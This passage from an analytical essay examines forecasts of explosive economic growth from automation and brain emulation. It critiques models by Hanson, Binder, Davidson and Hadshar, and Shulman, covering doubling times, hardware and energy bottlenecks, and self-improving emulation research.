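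It would be surprising if automating 4 per cent of labour's share could set this off, and the model produces that result mostly because of its value for ψ. With ψ at 0.89, every doubling of total computer use cuts prices by 46 per cent. Hanson chose this value, rather than measuring it, so that an economy growing at 4.3 per cent would produce the price declines of the time. That choice attributes all hardware progress to experience.

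Recent data suggest a lower ψ. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a continuous rate of 119 per cent. If ψ were 0.89, chip prices should have fallen at a continuous rate of about 106 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figure is 40 per cent, which would make ψ about one third. The comparison is rough, because makers of AI chips also learn from the rest of the chip industry. A lower ψ would let machines take over much more of the work before runaway growth began.

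It wouldn't necessarily prevent the runaway. If Hanson's other numbers are right and machines eventually do all the work, any positive ψ rules out steady growth. So his warning that the main model may be too conservative is reasonable, even though the 4 per cent threshold isn't believable.

### Automating one job at a time

The simplest model has an abrupt transition. Machines do no human jobs until their rent falls to the level of wages, and then they can do every job equally well. Hanson's second model spreads jobs along a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how much better humans are at them than computers. At any moment, computers do all the jobs below some border and humans do those above it. As hardware gets cheaper, the border moves up.

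Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that replaces a bookkeeper also raises the output of the people who still have work. Human wages can therefore rise through a long period of automation, as long as the economy grows faster than the population and plenty of jobs remain. When only a few jobs are left, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if there is a limit to how much better humans are than computers at any job, but they could keep rising if there is no limit.

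The growth formula has the same form, except that labour's exponent now shifts gradually to computers and there are two extra terms. One slows growth early on, when the border reaches jobs that humans do much better, and the other speeds it up near the end. A third model separates hardware from software and workers from their education, and gives much the same results.

In Hanson's example of how quickly the border could move, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter of the way along. Moving the border from the one-quarter point to the three-quarter point requires output per person to rise ninefold relative to the rent on a computer. One factor of three comes from the difference in human advantage, and the other from the fall in the human share of jobs from 75 to 25 per cent. Hardware prices fall fourfold over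 four years, so for the border to move that far in that time, output per person has to grow 2.25-fold, or about 22 per cent a year.

That example assumes very fast growth at the start, but even if output per person grew by only 2.8 per cent a year, as in Hanson's economy before machine labour, the same change would take about six years. The factor of three affects the timing much more. If humans were a thousand times better at the harder job relative to the easier one, the change would take about 21 years at the same growth rate. Hanson offers no evidence for the factor of three, so the model shows that automation could be sudden, but not that this is likely.

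### Instant factories and machines that never wear out

Hanson ignores wear on machines, which is a fairly harmless simplification. If computers lost a fifth of their usefulness each year, the rent on a $100,000 machine at 5 per cent interest would rise from $39,700 to about $59,700. Falling hardware prices would offset the increase in a little over a year. The steady growth rate wouldn't change, because constant wear raises the rent without affecting how fast it falls.

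Interest rates matter more. An economy growing at 45 per cent a year couldn't have an interest rate of 5 per cent, because investors would want to add new factories, roads and training worth four and a half times total output every year. Under the preferences Hanson suggests, the interest rate would roughly equal the growth rate. At 45 per cent interest, the rent on the $100,000 machine is about $79,700, twice as much as before. Machine labour would therefore stay expensive for about two years longer than in the low-interest example, although its price would still halve every two years after that.

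The assumption that most inflates the result is that factories can produce any number of computers at once. The price of a computer in the model is therefore just its production cost, because demand can never exceed supply and push the price higher.

United States import prices for computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose by 26.5 per cent in the year to October 2026, the largest increase in records that go back to the 1990s, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October* (2026). Firms that couldn't get the newest chips turned to NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, according to 정 (2026) in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100's rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in a month, although a chip of that age would normally be losing value.

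The price customers pay for AI output, by contrast, has plunged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Machine labour can evidently get cheaper for a while even as hardware gets more expensive, at least when developers can improve the software. If nobody knew how to redesign emulations, their owners could not offset a chip shortage this way, and it would directly raise the cost of their workers.

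A short slowdown doesn't end a trend that has lasted for decades. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The number of machines can also grow as fast as Hanson's model needs. The model requires growth of about 2.2-fold a year, and Emberson puts the growth of AI computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year.

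But chipmakers achieved that growth while AI chips were a small part of the world economy. In Hanson's fast-growing economy, with interest at 45 per cent, about 27 per cent of all output would go into new computers every year. Manufacturers would have to keep more than doubling the stock of machines at that scale, and the equation leaves out the time needed to build the factories and power stations they would require.

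## How fast an automated economy could double

Hanson's 2001 equation gives an automated economy a doubling time of about 18 months. In his best-known forecast, *The Age of Em*, the baseline economy doubles at least once a month, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Doubling monthly would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

Hanson's main argument for the monthly figure extends a pattern in the history of economic growth. Other researchers have since estimated how long present-day factories would take to build copies of themselves. Their method accounts for construction times and energy, which the 2001 equation omits, and gives doubling times of several months to a few years.

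### Foragers, farmers and industry

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. Our ancestors grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about four million at the start of farming, which is nearly nine doublings, or one every 250,000 years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as in the farming era.

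If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the doubling time would fall from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. Yet Hanson wrote that the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

His shorter range probably comes from a different starting point. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) preferred a curve in which industrial growth is still accelerating and will eventually double output every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and nine days, close to "a week to a month". But if industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, industry grows about 144 times as fast as farming, not 60 times. Using 6.3 years throughout gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, the 1998 paper's forecast. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) similarly gives seven to sixteen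 days.

The 2004 essay also describes how quickly the change might come if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. In its example, the world economy is growing at 6 per cent a year in 2040 and 8 per cent in 2042, an increase people might just notice. Growth then reaches 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046.

Hal Finney, who forwarded the essay to a mailing list, pointed out that Hanson had earlier doubted whether any single technology could raise growth so much so quickly. A possible answer in the essay is that 70 per cent of world income goes to labour. Cheaper energy or new land would affect much smaller parts of the economy.

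### Two curves and very different forecasts

Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years. The economist Brad De Long worked out most of them from population figures by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person.

Hanson fitted two kinds of curve to them. For one, he added four quantities that each grow at a different steady rate. For the other, he combined three such quantities with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), in which x is the output of the old economy and y is the output of the new one. A large a makes the switch to the new economy sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry.

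| | Four terms added | Three terms joined by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Industry's eventual doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from earlier data (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |
| Doubling time after the next transition | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

Hanson preferred the second curve, partly because one of the first curve's four terms has no obvious historical meaning. But the two fit the past about equally well, and the first predicted the twentieth century much better. The next doubling time must be about two weeks under one curve but could be as long as four years under the other.

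Growth since 2000 also counts against the second curve. By Hanson's figures, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, estimates that it only doubled. So there is little sign that the economy is heading for a doubling time of six years. If the starting doubling time is 15 years, a monthly doubling is near the fast end of the range.

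The range comes from only two transitions. Hanson sometimes adds a third, between the growth of animal brains and the growth of the human population, but this compares the size of brains with the number of people. He also had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, so his figure of 250,000 years for foragers depends almost entirely on them. A researcher who had modelled the same history, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no more useful than informal argument.

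Roodman treats history as a whole rather than dividing it into eras, and finds that the larger the world economy has become, the faster it has grown on average. If growth has accelerated continuously, there is no typical jump between eras to extend into the future. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, but its average error was 10 per cent and it predicted infinite output in 2004.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

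Caplan wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, much less a month, whatever happens with AI. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good locations. He also thought the forecast of monthly doubling was so extraordinary that it needed far stronger evidence than a pattern in past growth figures.

Hanson replied that somebody could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to do so. In the comments on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky asked what part of the economy could not double in a year even with the most advanced nanotechnology.

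Caplan's "never" is too strong. Zoning could slow growth in most countries, but for him to be right it would have to do so in all of them, permanently. Still, Hanson's reply shows only that people can overcome obstacles given enough time. Farming and industry took many generations to spread, so those transitions don't show that builders could put up a power station in a few weeks. Whether there is a bottleneck depends on how long particular things take to make.

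### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with fixed technology if it reinvests all its output. For example, suppose an economy makes only machines and power stations, robots do all the work at no cost, and equipment never wears out. Making one machine a year ties up one machine and a quarter of a power station. Making one power station a year ties up four machines and one power station.

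Suppose the economy has eight machines and two power stations. It uses half of each to make four machines a year, and the other half to make one power station a year. Both stocks then grow at 50 per cent a year. If new equipment starts work as soon as it is finished, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.5, or 1.4 years.

No other mix of equipment can sustain faster growth. An economy with eight machines and only one power station would have machines idle for lack of power. It would do best to build only power stations for about eight months, after which it could grow at 50 per cent a year. If a tenth of all equipment wore out each year, steady growth would fall to 40 per cent.

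For an economy with many sectors, the calculation uses this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of each sector's yearly output. Per unit of output, A gives the materials that each sector uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it ties up. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation with nothing left over. In the two-product example, A and D are zero.

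### A year to double with today's methods

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables that list what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and figures for how much equipment each sector has and how fast it wears out. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same.

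Every worker's replacement needs computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000 and can do about 30 × 10^15 operations a second. The building, cooling, power supply and networking bring the total to about $425,000. Binder assumes that 10^15 operations a second is enough to match a human brain. This follows an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 × 10^15 operations a second. One server can therefore replace about 130 workers.

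Binder says such a server would pay for itself in about a week. But in his appendix he values the labour of those 130 people at $70,000 each, or $9.1 million a year in total, and at that rate the server would take about 17 days to pay for itself. The difference has little effect on growth because computing is a small cost either way.

Hardware would be a large cost for the emulations in Hanson's 1994 example. On his guess about memory, one emulation would fill the fast memory of about 460 of the newest chips, or 58 servers. At $425,000 per server, that would cost about $25 million. An emulation working round the clock could do the jobs of about four people, whose combined wages would take 80 years to cover that price. Engineers could surely design a cheaper machine for the purpose, but Binder's calculation fits learned AI systems much better than emulations.

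Replacing manual workers also requires robots. Binder assumes a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Most humanoid robots now cost far more, but AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized model. A low price doesn't mean a robot can do a human's job, but Binder assumes that advanced AI will solve that problem.

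This table gives the economy's doubling time in years as Binder adds each cost in turn.

| | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Adding robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Adding construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Adding consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

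Binder expects a robot economy to run its plants at a level between those in the last two columns. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, the 0.9 in the second row would become 1.5.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Binder estimates that this change would take several years, so the first doubling would probably be much slower than the table suggests.

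### Delays and consumption

Delays matter more when an economy is growing fast. If output doubles every ten months, it doubles more than twice while materials sit in an unfinished factory for two years. In the two-product economy above, a one-year delay before any new equipment could start work would cut growth from 50 to 35 per cent a year.

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials throughout the job, so the average piece sits unused for only about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Before adding the higher costs of mining and energy, he raised the wait for structures to two years, and his estimated doubling time was still about 17 months.

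Consumption makes a bigger difference. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how quickly an economy should grow if its members want to consume some of their income along the way:

growth = (λ − ρ) / η

λ is the Von Neumann rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A ρ of 10 per cent a year and an η of 1.5 closely reproduce the last row of the table. People who cared less about the future would save less, and growth would be slower.

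One reader of the series asked who would want so much output, since people can't use a new car every other day. Most of the output would be machines, metal and buildings, but somebody still has to want what they eventually produce. Binder answers that countries would want the output because they compete with each other. Suppose two countries start equal and could both grow at 80 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. If they are military rivals, the slower one might find that hard to ignore. Without such rivalry, the objection would be much stronger.

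### Running short of oil

In Binder's model, poorer ores of all kinds lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points. As miners turn to poorer copper ore, they dig up and process more rock for each tonne of metal, so they need about twice as much equipment per tonne by the time the economy is five times its present size. But mining makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new equipment, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

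Oil is a much bigger problem, because people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building a fourfold larger stock of equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but Binder thinks burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, before accounting for delays or consumption. The growth rate falls from 79 per cent a year to 45 per cent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, and to 50 per cent with nuclear power.

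In his more optimistic main table, Binder allows for the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the cost of mining, which leaves growth at 70 per cent a year. Applying his delays and savings to the solar figure instead gives growth of about 20 per cent a year, so the economy doubles in three and a half years. Even that may be too fast, because four hours of storage can't keep a grid running overnight, as Binder later agreed.

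A doubling time of three and a half years would still be more than four times as fast as today's. But Binder's tables don't account for elections, planning inquiries or wars. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and Caplan's political bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slower growth than the tables allow. But Caplan's claim that the economy could never double in a year also requires a physical limit, and Binder did not find one.

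### Growth without cheaper computers

In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about a year even though the price of computing power never falls. The economy in Hanson's 2001 model takes 16 years to double when hardware prices are constant.

The main reason is that nothing in Binder's basic calculation is in fixed supply. Twice as many mines, mills, robots and servers produce exactly twice as much, so each round of investment is as productive as the one before. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, as if land or some other fixed input accounted for the remaining 0.23. Investment in his model therefore soon stops being worthwhile unless technology improves or hardware gets cheaper.

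The two models conflict less over the first few doublings. With Hanson's exponents, each doubling of all inputs lowers output per unit of input by 15 per cent, so it is 38 per cent lower after three doublings and 80 per cent lower after ten. His formula gives only the economy's eventual steady growth rate, so an economy that could at first double in a year might double several times before slowing to that rate.

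On Binder's figures, depletion would have a similar effect. If mining of all kinds, including oil and gas, needed ten times as much equipment, growth would fall from 79 to 32 per cent a year, and at twenty times it would fall to 17 per cent. But the need for extra equipment would build up over several doublings. Mining takes up so little of the supply chain that Hanson's 0.23 is probably too large a share for fixed resources at the start. It could become more realistic as the economy runs out of cheap energy and suitable land.

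This supports the idea that copying workers could by itself cause rapid growth, for which Hanson's 2001 numbers provide little evidence. But in Binder's model, the hardware that sets the pace is all equipment, and data centres are only about 0.5 per cent of output.

### Old recipes and shorter-lived machines

Firms choose production methods to suit today's prices. They buy labour-saving machines because labour is expensive, and build things to last for decades because interest rates are low. If robots were cheap and growth very fast, both choices would be mistakes. A machine built to last 30 years, for example, would do nearly all its work after the economy had grown so large that the machine's output hardly mattered.

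Later in the series, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if firms chose methods to suit cheap robot labour, considering only methods that exist now or existed in the past. Firms would no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They would build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, and construction crews would match the fastest times ever achieved. Some industries would go back to old methods, such as those of 1947, which used more workers but less equipment per tonne of product. If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's.

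His central estimate is growth of 100 to 200 per cent a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Subtracting consumption as before lengthens that to about seven to fourteen months.

The longer end of the range is better supported. Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, which, together with faster construction, gives a doubling time of about nine months. The gains from lighter equipment depend partly on how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of machine or building. The AI model Claude roughly estimated those limits without using measurements. Binder also didn't recalculate the effect of running out of oil, which could easily cancel much of the improvement.

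### Forethought's robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar figure with a much simpler calculation. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper's note prints "billion" instead of "trillion", but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, they could replace all their capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock work and better management by AI to reduce this to about a year or less.

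They also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume a robot working day and night could do six times as much work. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. But to grow this fast, firms would have to build new robot factories instead of using existing ones, and spread the cost over about a year instead of ten. This raises the payback time to one to two years, or perhaps half that if AI also does the design and office work involved in making robots.

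The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and both calculations use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion is also more cautious than their calculation. They expect the number of robots to double over "a few years" at first.

Before that, they expect a stage in which people do the physical work under AI direction. If AI told each worker what to do through a phone and earpiece, average workers might become twice as productive and average firms three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Multiplying them assumes that the gains don't overlap, but better-run firms presumably produce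 more partly because their workers are more productive. The estimate also assumes that millions of office workers would accept manual jobs.

Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From past learning rates, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. For an upper limit on speed, they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

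Flies and rats show that physics allows complicated things to reproduce quickly, but they don't show that a factory for turbines or chips could do so. Learning rates are no more reliable when extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. When Davidson and Hadshar extend them from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that exist today to the 100 trillion that sunlight might support, their fastest case has robots doubling in less than a second. Learning would probably shorten the doubling time, but this method can't show by how much.

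### Are chip plants the tightest limit?

Some readers thought Binder's series overlooked the hardest thing to build, advanced chip plants. One commenter had expected these to be the main bottleneck, since doubling their output every year with current technology might be difficult. Chip-making has a very long supply chain, and more money may not speed it up much. Another asked whether only the most advanced chips would be scarce, because they need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, while plants for older designs might be much easier to copy.

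Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the equipment in a fast-growing economy to slow its growth, and that if chip plants take a long time to build, firms can start more of them earlier. This argument applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, but his results for the transition from today's economy also made him doubt that chips would be the bottleneck. He said that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his tables.

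His argument is sound if the central estimate of computing power is right. At 130 workers per server, replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take 1.2 million servers, or about 10 million chips, drawing about 15 gigawatts of electricity. If each worker took a hundred times as much computing power to replace, which is within Carlsmith's range, replacing them all would take a billion chips and 1,500 gigawatts, more than all American power stations can produce at once. The dispute over chip plants is therefore largely about how much computing power a machine worker needs.

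Recent growth in AI hardware partly supports both sides. Emberson's estimate that total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year includes improvements in the chips. Dividing it by Epoch AI's figure for the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives growth in spending of about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling about every ten and a half months. So chipmakers have already expanded the supply of AI chips at roughly the pace that Binder's economy requires. But part of that growth may have come from switching plants over from making other chips, which can only happen once.

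The record rise in American import prices and the higher rent for old H100s suggest that supply is not keeping up with demand, and memory could be an even tighter limit for emulations. These prices show that chips are scarce when demand rises faster than manufacturers planned for, but not whether chips would still be scarce after several years of building new plants, which is the question Binder's model addresses.

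Within the model, power is a much tighter limit than data centres. Binder compares sectors by how long each one's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from its suppliers. This takes about ten days for data centres and about 1.6 years for a power industry that uses today's solar panels, by far the longest of any sector. The comparison has no separate figure for chip plants, so it can't settle the argument about them.

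### What a monthly doubling would require

None of these calculations gives a doubling time as short as a month with existing methods. Even Binder's fastest estimate, which uses old recipes and lighter equipment and assumes no consumption, is four months. Hanson's forecast therefore requires better production technology as well as a large supply of workers. Emulated engineers might develop that technology, but growth would then depend on what they invented as well as on how many emulations the factories could run.

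Binder has tried to estimate what such technology could do for energy, the sector that limits growth most in his tables. He designed a solar power system with very thin panels that need to last only one year. Its materials take so little energy to make that the system could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories that build it and twelve days of transport delay at each step. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer to reproduce than the power system because their supply chains are longer.

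Running emulations faster would speed up design and planning, but it wouldn't make concrete set sooner or shorten the chemical steps in a chip plant. An advanced chip now takes about 90 days to make. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold while the chip was being made. Manufacturers would have to start eight times as many chips as they needed at the time, or find a much faster way to make them.

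## Emulated researchers improving emulation software

Emulated engineers could also improve the software that runs them. If they halved the computing power an emulation needs, the same machines could run twice as many engineers, without waiting for factories to build more. On 22 November 2008, Hanson and Shulman each published a post on *Overcoming Bias* about how large such gains could be.

### The race to a cheaper emulation

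Hanson's post, *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), starts with investors who think an emulation may soon be possible. He doubts anyone could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1 per cent chance of success, but he expects dozens of groups to try once the cost falls below a billion. In his scenario, most fail within a decade. The groups aim first for accuracy, however much computing it takes, and eventually one makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

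An early emulation may cost far too much to employ, so the leading team tries many ways to simplify the model, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expects cost reductions of several orders of magnitude to come easily, and further reductions to quickly become hard to find. A few insights would bring large gains, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements.

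If hardware prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's 2001 paper, a thousandfold saving takes 20 years. A team that found the same saving in software within a year or two would get it at least 18 years sooner. So even in Hanson's account, hardware doesn't determine the pace at the very beginning.

He doubted this would put one team far ahead. He couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could probably copy a successful approach without starting over, and the leader would be at most about a year in front. The first team to make a working emulation might not be the first to sell one, or the first to make one really cheap. As the easy savings ran out, the economy would settle into a new and faster steady growth rate, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry.

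### Shulman's equation

In Hanson's story, a team starts selling emulations when they cost much less to run than skilled humans earn. Shulman pointed out in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the team should then stop hiring humans too. Running another copy of one of its own engineers costs less, and the copy already knows the project. If the work requires another skill, an emulation can learn it at high speed before the team copies it. Since the team can copy the workers it needs, hardware becomes the limit on further progress.

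Shulman described the result with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, so it rises as the computing power needed per emulation falls. Then:

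ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of emulated researchers at work, each of whom adds one researcher-year to s every year. More knowledge raises e, so the same hardware runs more researchers. Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run.

He claimed that steady doubling requires e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different function for each amount of hardware. He said self-improvement would become very slow with much less hardware and lead to an immediate explosion with ten times as much. He didn't give a formula for e(s), and one reader asked whether anybody could explain the passage using equations.

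### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

A simple choice is e = k × s^p, where e is efficiency, s is cumulative research, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^p. Efficiency therefore rises by 41 per cent if p is 1/2, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2.

For any p except 1, the solution is:

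s^(1−p) = s₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) × h × k × t

Here s₀ is the stock of knowledge at the start. If p is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero and s becomes infinite after s₀ / ((p − 1) × N₀) years, where N₀ is the number of emulated researchers at the start. If p equals 1, s = s₀ × exp(hkt), and knowledge doubles every 0.693/(hk) years.

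Suppose 1,000 people worked for ten years to build the first affordable emulation, so s₀ is 10,000 researcher-years. Then 1,000 emulations running at human speed replace them. The table shows how long the project takes to reach each level of efficiency on the same hardware.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after t years, compared with the start | 1 + 0.05t | exp(0.1t) | 1 / (1 − 0.1t)² |
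| Twice as efficient | 20 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Four times | 60 years | 13.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Eight times | 140 years | 20.8 years | 6.5 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 10 years |

In the first column, the project gains room for 50 more researchers every year, which matters less as the workforce grows. In the last column, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. The infinity can't be literal, because reproducing a given mind must take some minimum amount of computing, but the equation may still describe growth well until the project gets near that limit.

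The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a narrow group of functions e(s) lies between the second and third cases. If e(s) were s × log(s), for example, growth would keep speeding up without reaching infinity at a finite date.

### Ten times the hardware

If the project has ten times as much hardware, it starts with 10,000 emulated researchers, and every time in the table is a tenth as long. Efficiency then doubles after two years in the first column, after about eight months in the second and after three and a half months in the third, where it becomes infinite after one year. But growth still slows in the first column, and efficiency still doubles at regular intervals in the second.

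This is true of any function e(s). Dividing both sides of Shulman's equation by h gives ds/d(ht) = e(s), in which hardware appears only as part of h × t, the total computer time used. Reaching a given level of knowledge takes a fixed amount of computer time, and ten times as many computers supply it in a tenth of the calendar time. Ord's test for runaway growth leads to the same conclusion. For Shulman's equation, it gives the time for s to reach infinity as (1/h) × ∫ds/e(s), integrated from s₀ to infinity. If the integral is infinite, this time remains infinite with ten times as much hardware.

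So Shulman's claim that more hardware turns steady growth into an explosion doesn't follow from his equation. He is right that growth at a particular rate g needs a different function for each h, namely e = (g/h) × s. But whenever e is proportional to s, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling, and the amount affects only the speed. He also argued that with little hardware, each software improvement adds so little research power that diminishing returns may use it up. The improvement does add fewer researchers when there is less hardware, but it increases their number by the same percentage, so the amount of hardware wouldn't affect whether diminishing returns use up the gain.

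His argument works better if human researchers stay on the project. Suppose 5,000 humans work alongside 50 emulations. Doubling the software's efficiency adds 50 researchers and raises total research by 1 per cent. If the project has hardware for 50,000 emulations, the same improvement raises total research by 91 per cent. With humans on the project, more hardware does change the path, because the feedback hardly matters until emulations do most of the research.

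He could also be right about speed without runaway growth. He expected a well-supplied project to run "many millions of copies" at once. Even a million would be a thousand times the workforce in the table, so with p at 1/2, efficiency would double in a week, rise eightfold in seven weeks, and be 51 times as high after a year. Without the feedback, a million researchers would never get cheaper to run, but they would still raise efficiency about tenfold in the year. At the hardware price of $100,000 per emulation used earlier, their rent would be about $40 billion.

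Ord makes a similar point about AI research in general. Even if automation only made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of its trajectory, a decade of progress would happen every year, which would bring many of the same dangers.

### A million researchers on one problem

All these numbers depend on the assumption that a million researchers make a thousand times as much progress as a thousand do. Hanson later gave several reasons to doubt that assumption, in reply to readers of *The Age of Em* who told him that designed AI would arrive within hours of the first emulations. Shulman had raised a similar possibility in 2008, when he asked whether a million copies, each running at a thousand times human speed after a century of study, could really fail to build superhuman AI in a month.

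Hanson considered an extreme version of the claim, in which a million emulated researchers replace a thousand average human ones. Each emulation would be a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and would run a million times faster than a human. If progress rose in proportion, it would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

He answered that a million such emulations would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. At $100,000 per human-speed emulation, the hardware would cost hundreds of times the world's yearly output. This objection rules out the extreme version but not the million human-speed copies in the example above, which would cost a millionth as much.

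His more important argument was that research has diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers in a field may double the number of papers without coming close to doubling useful progress. He said that where economists have measured the relation, progress seems closer to the square root of the number of researchers. He added that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that countries that spend more on research don't grow noticeably faster.

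If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (p = 1/2), a thousand times as many researchers would make only about 32 times as much progress. In the example, a million emulations would then take about nine months instead of a week to double efficiency, and nine years instead of seven weeks to increase it eightfold.

It also changes how good the returns must be for runaway growth. If progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, the equation becomes, apart from a constant:

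ds/dt = (h × e(s))^λ

With e = k × s^p, growth is now faster than exponential only if λ × p is above 1. If p is 2 and λ is 1/2, the growth in the last column of the table becomes exponential. Ten times the hardware still doesn't change the shape of the growth path, but it speeds the project up by 10^λ, or about threefold if λ is 1/2.

Hanson's evidence for the square root applies better to the whole economy than to a single software project. A shopkeeper who finds a better way to arrange the stock is innovating without doing research, but nearly all improvements to emulation software would come from people whose job was to improve it. The comparison between countries is also weak, because a country can use discoveries made elsewhere. And if most savings come from many small shortcuts, as Hanson himself expected, separate teams could look for them at the same time without interfering with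 each other much. λ for this work is probably above 1/2, though a million people would surely duplicate some of each other's efforts.

An emulation project could also avoid some of the crowding by running its researchers faster. The hardware for a million engineers at human speed could instead run a thousand at 1,000 times that speed, leaving no more engineers to coordinate than before. Hanson thought doubling researchers' speed would also produce much less than double the useful innovation. That seems right wherever researchers have to wait for something that doesn't speed up with them.

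### Waiting for tests

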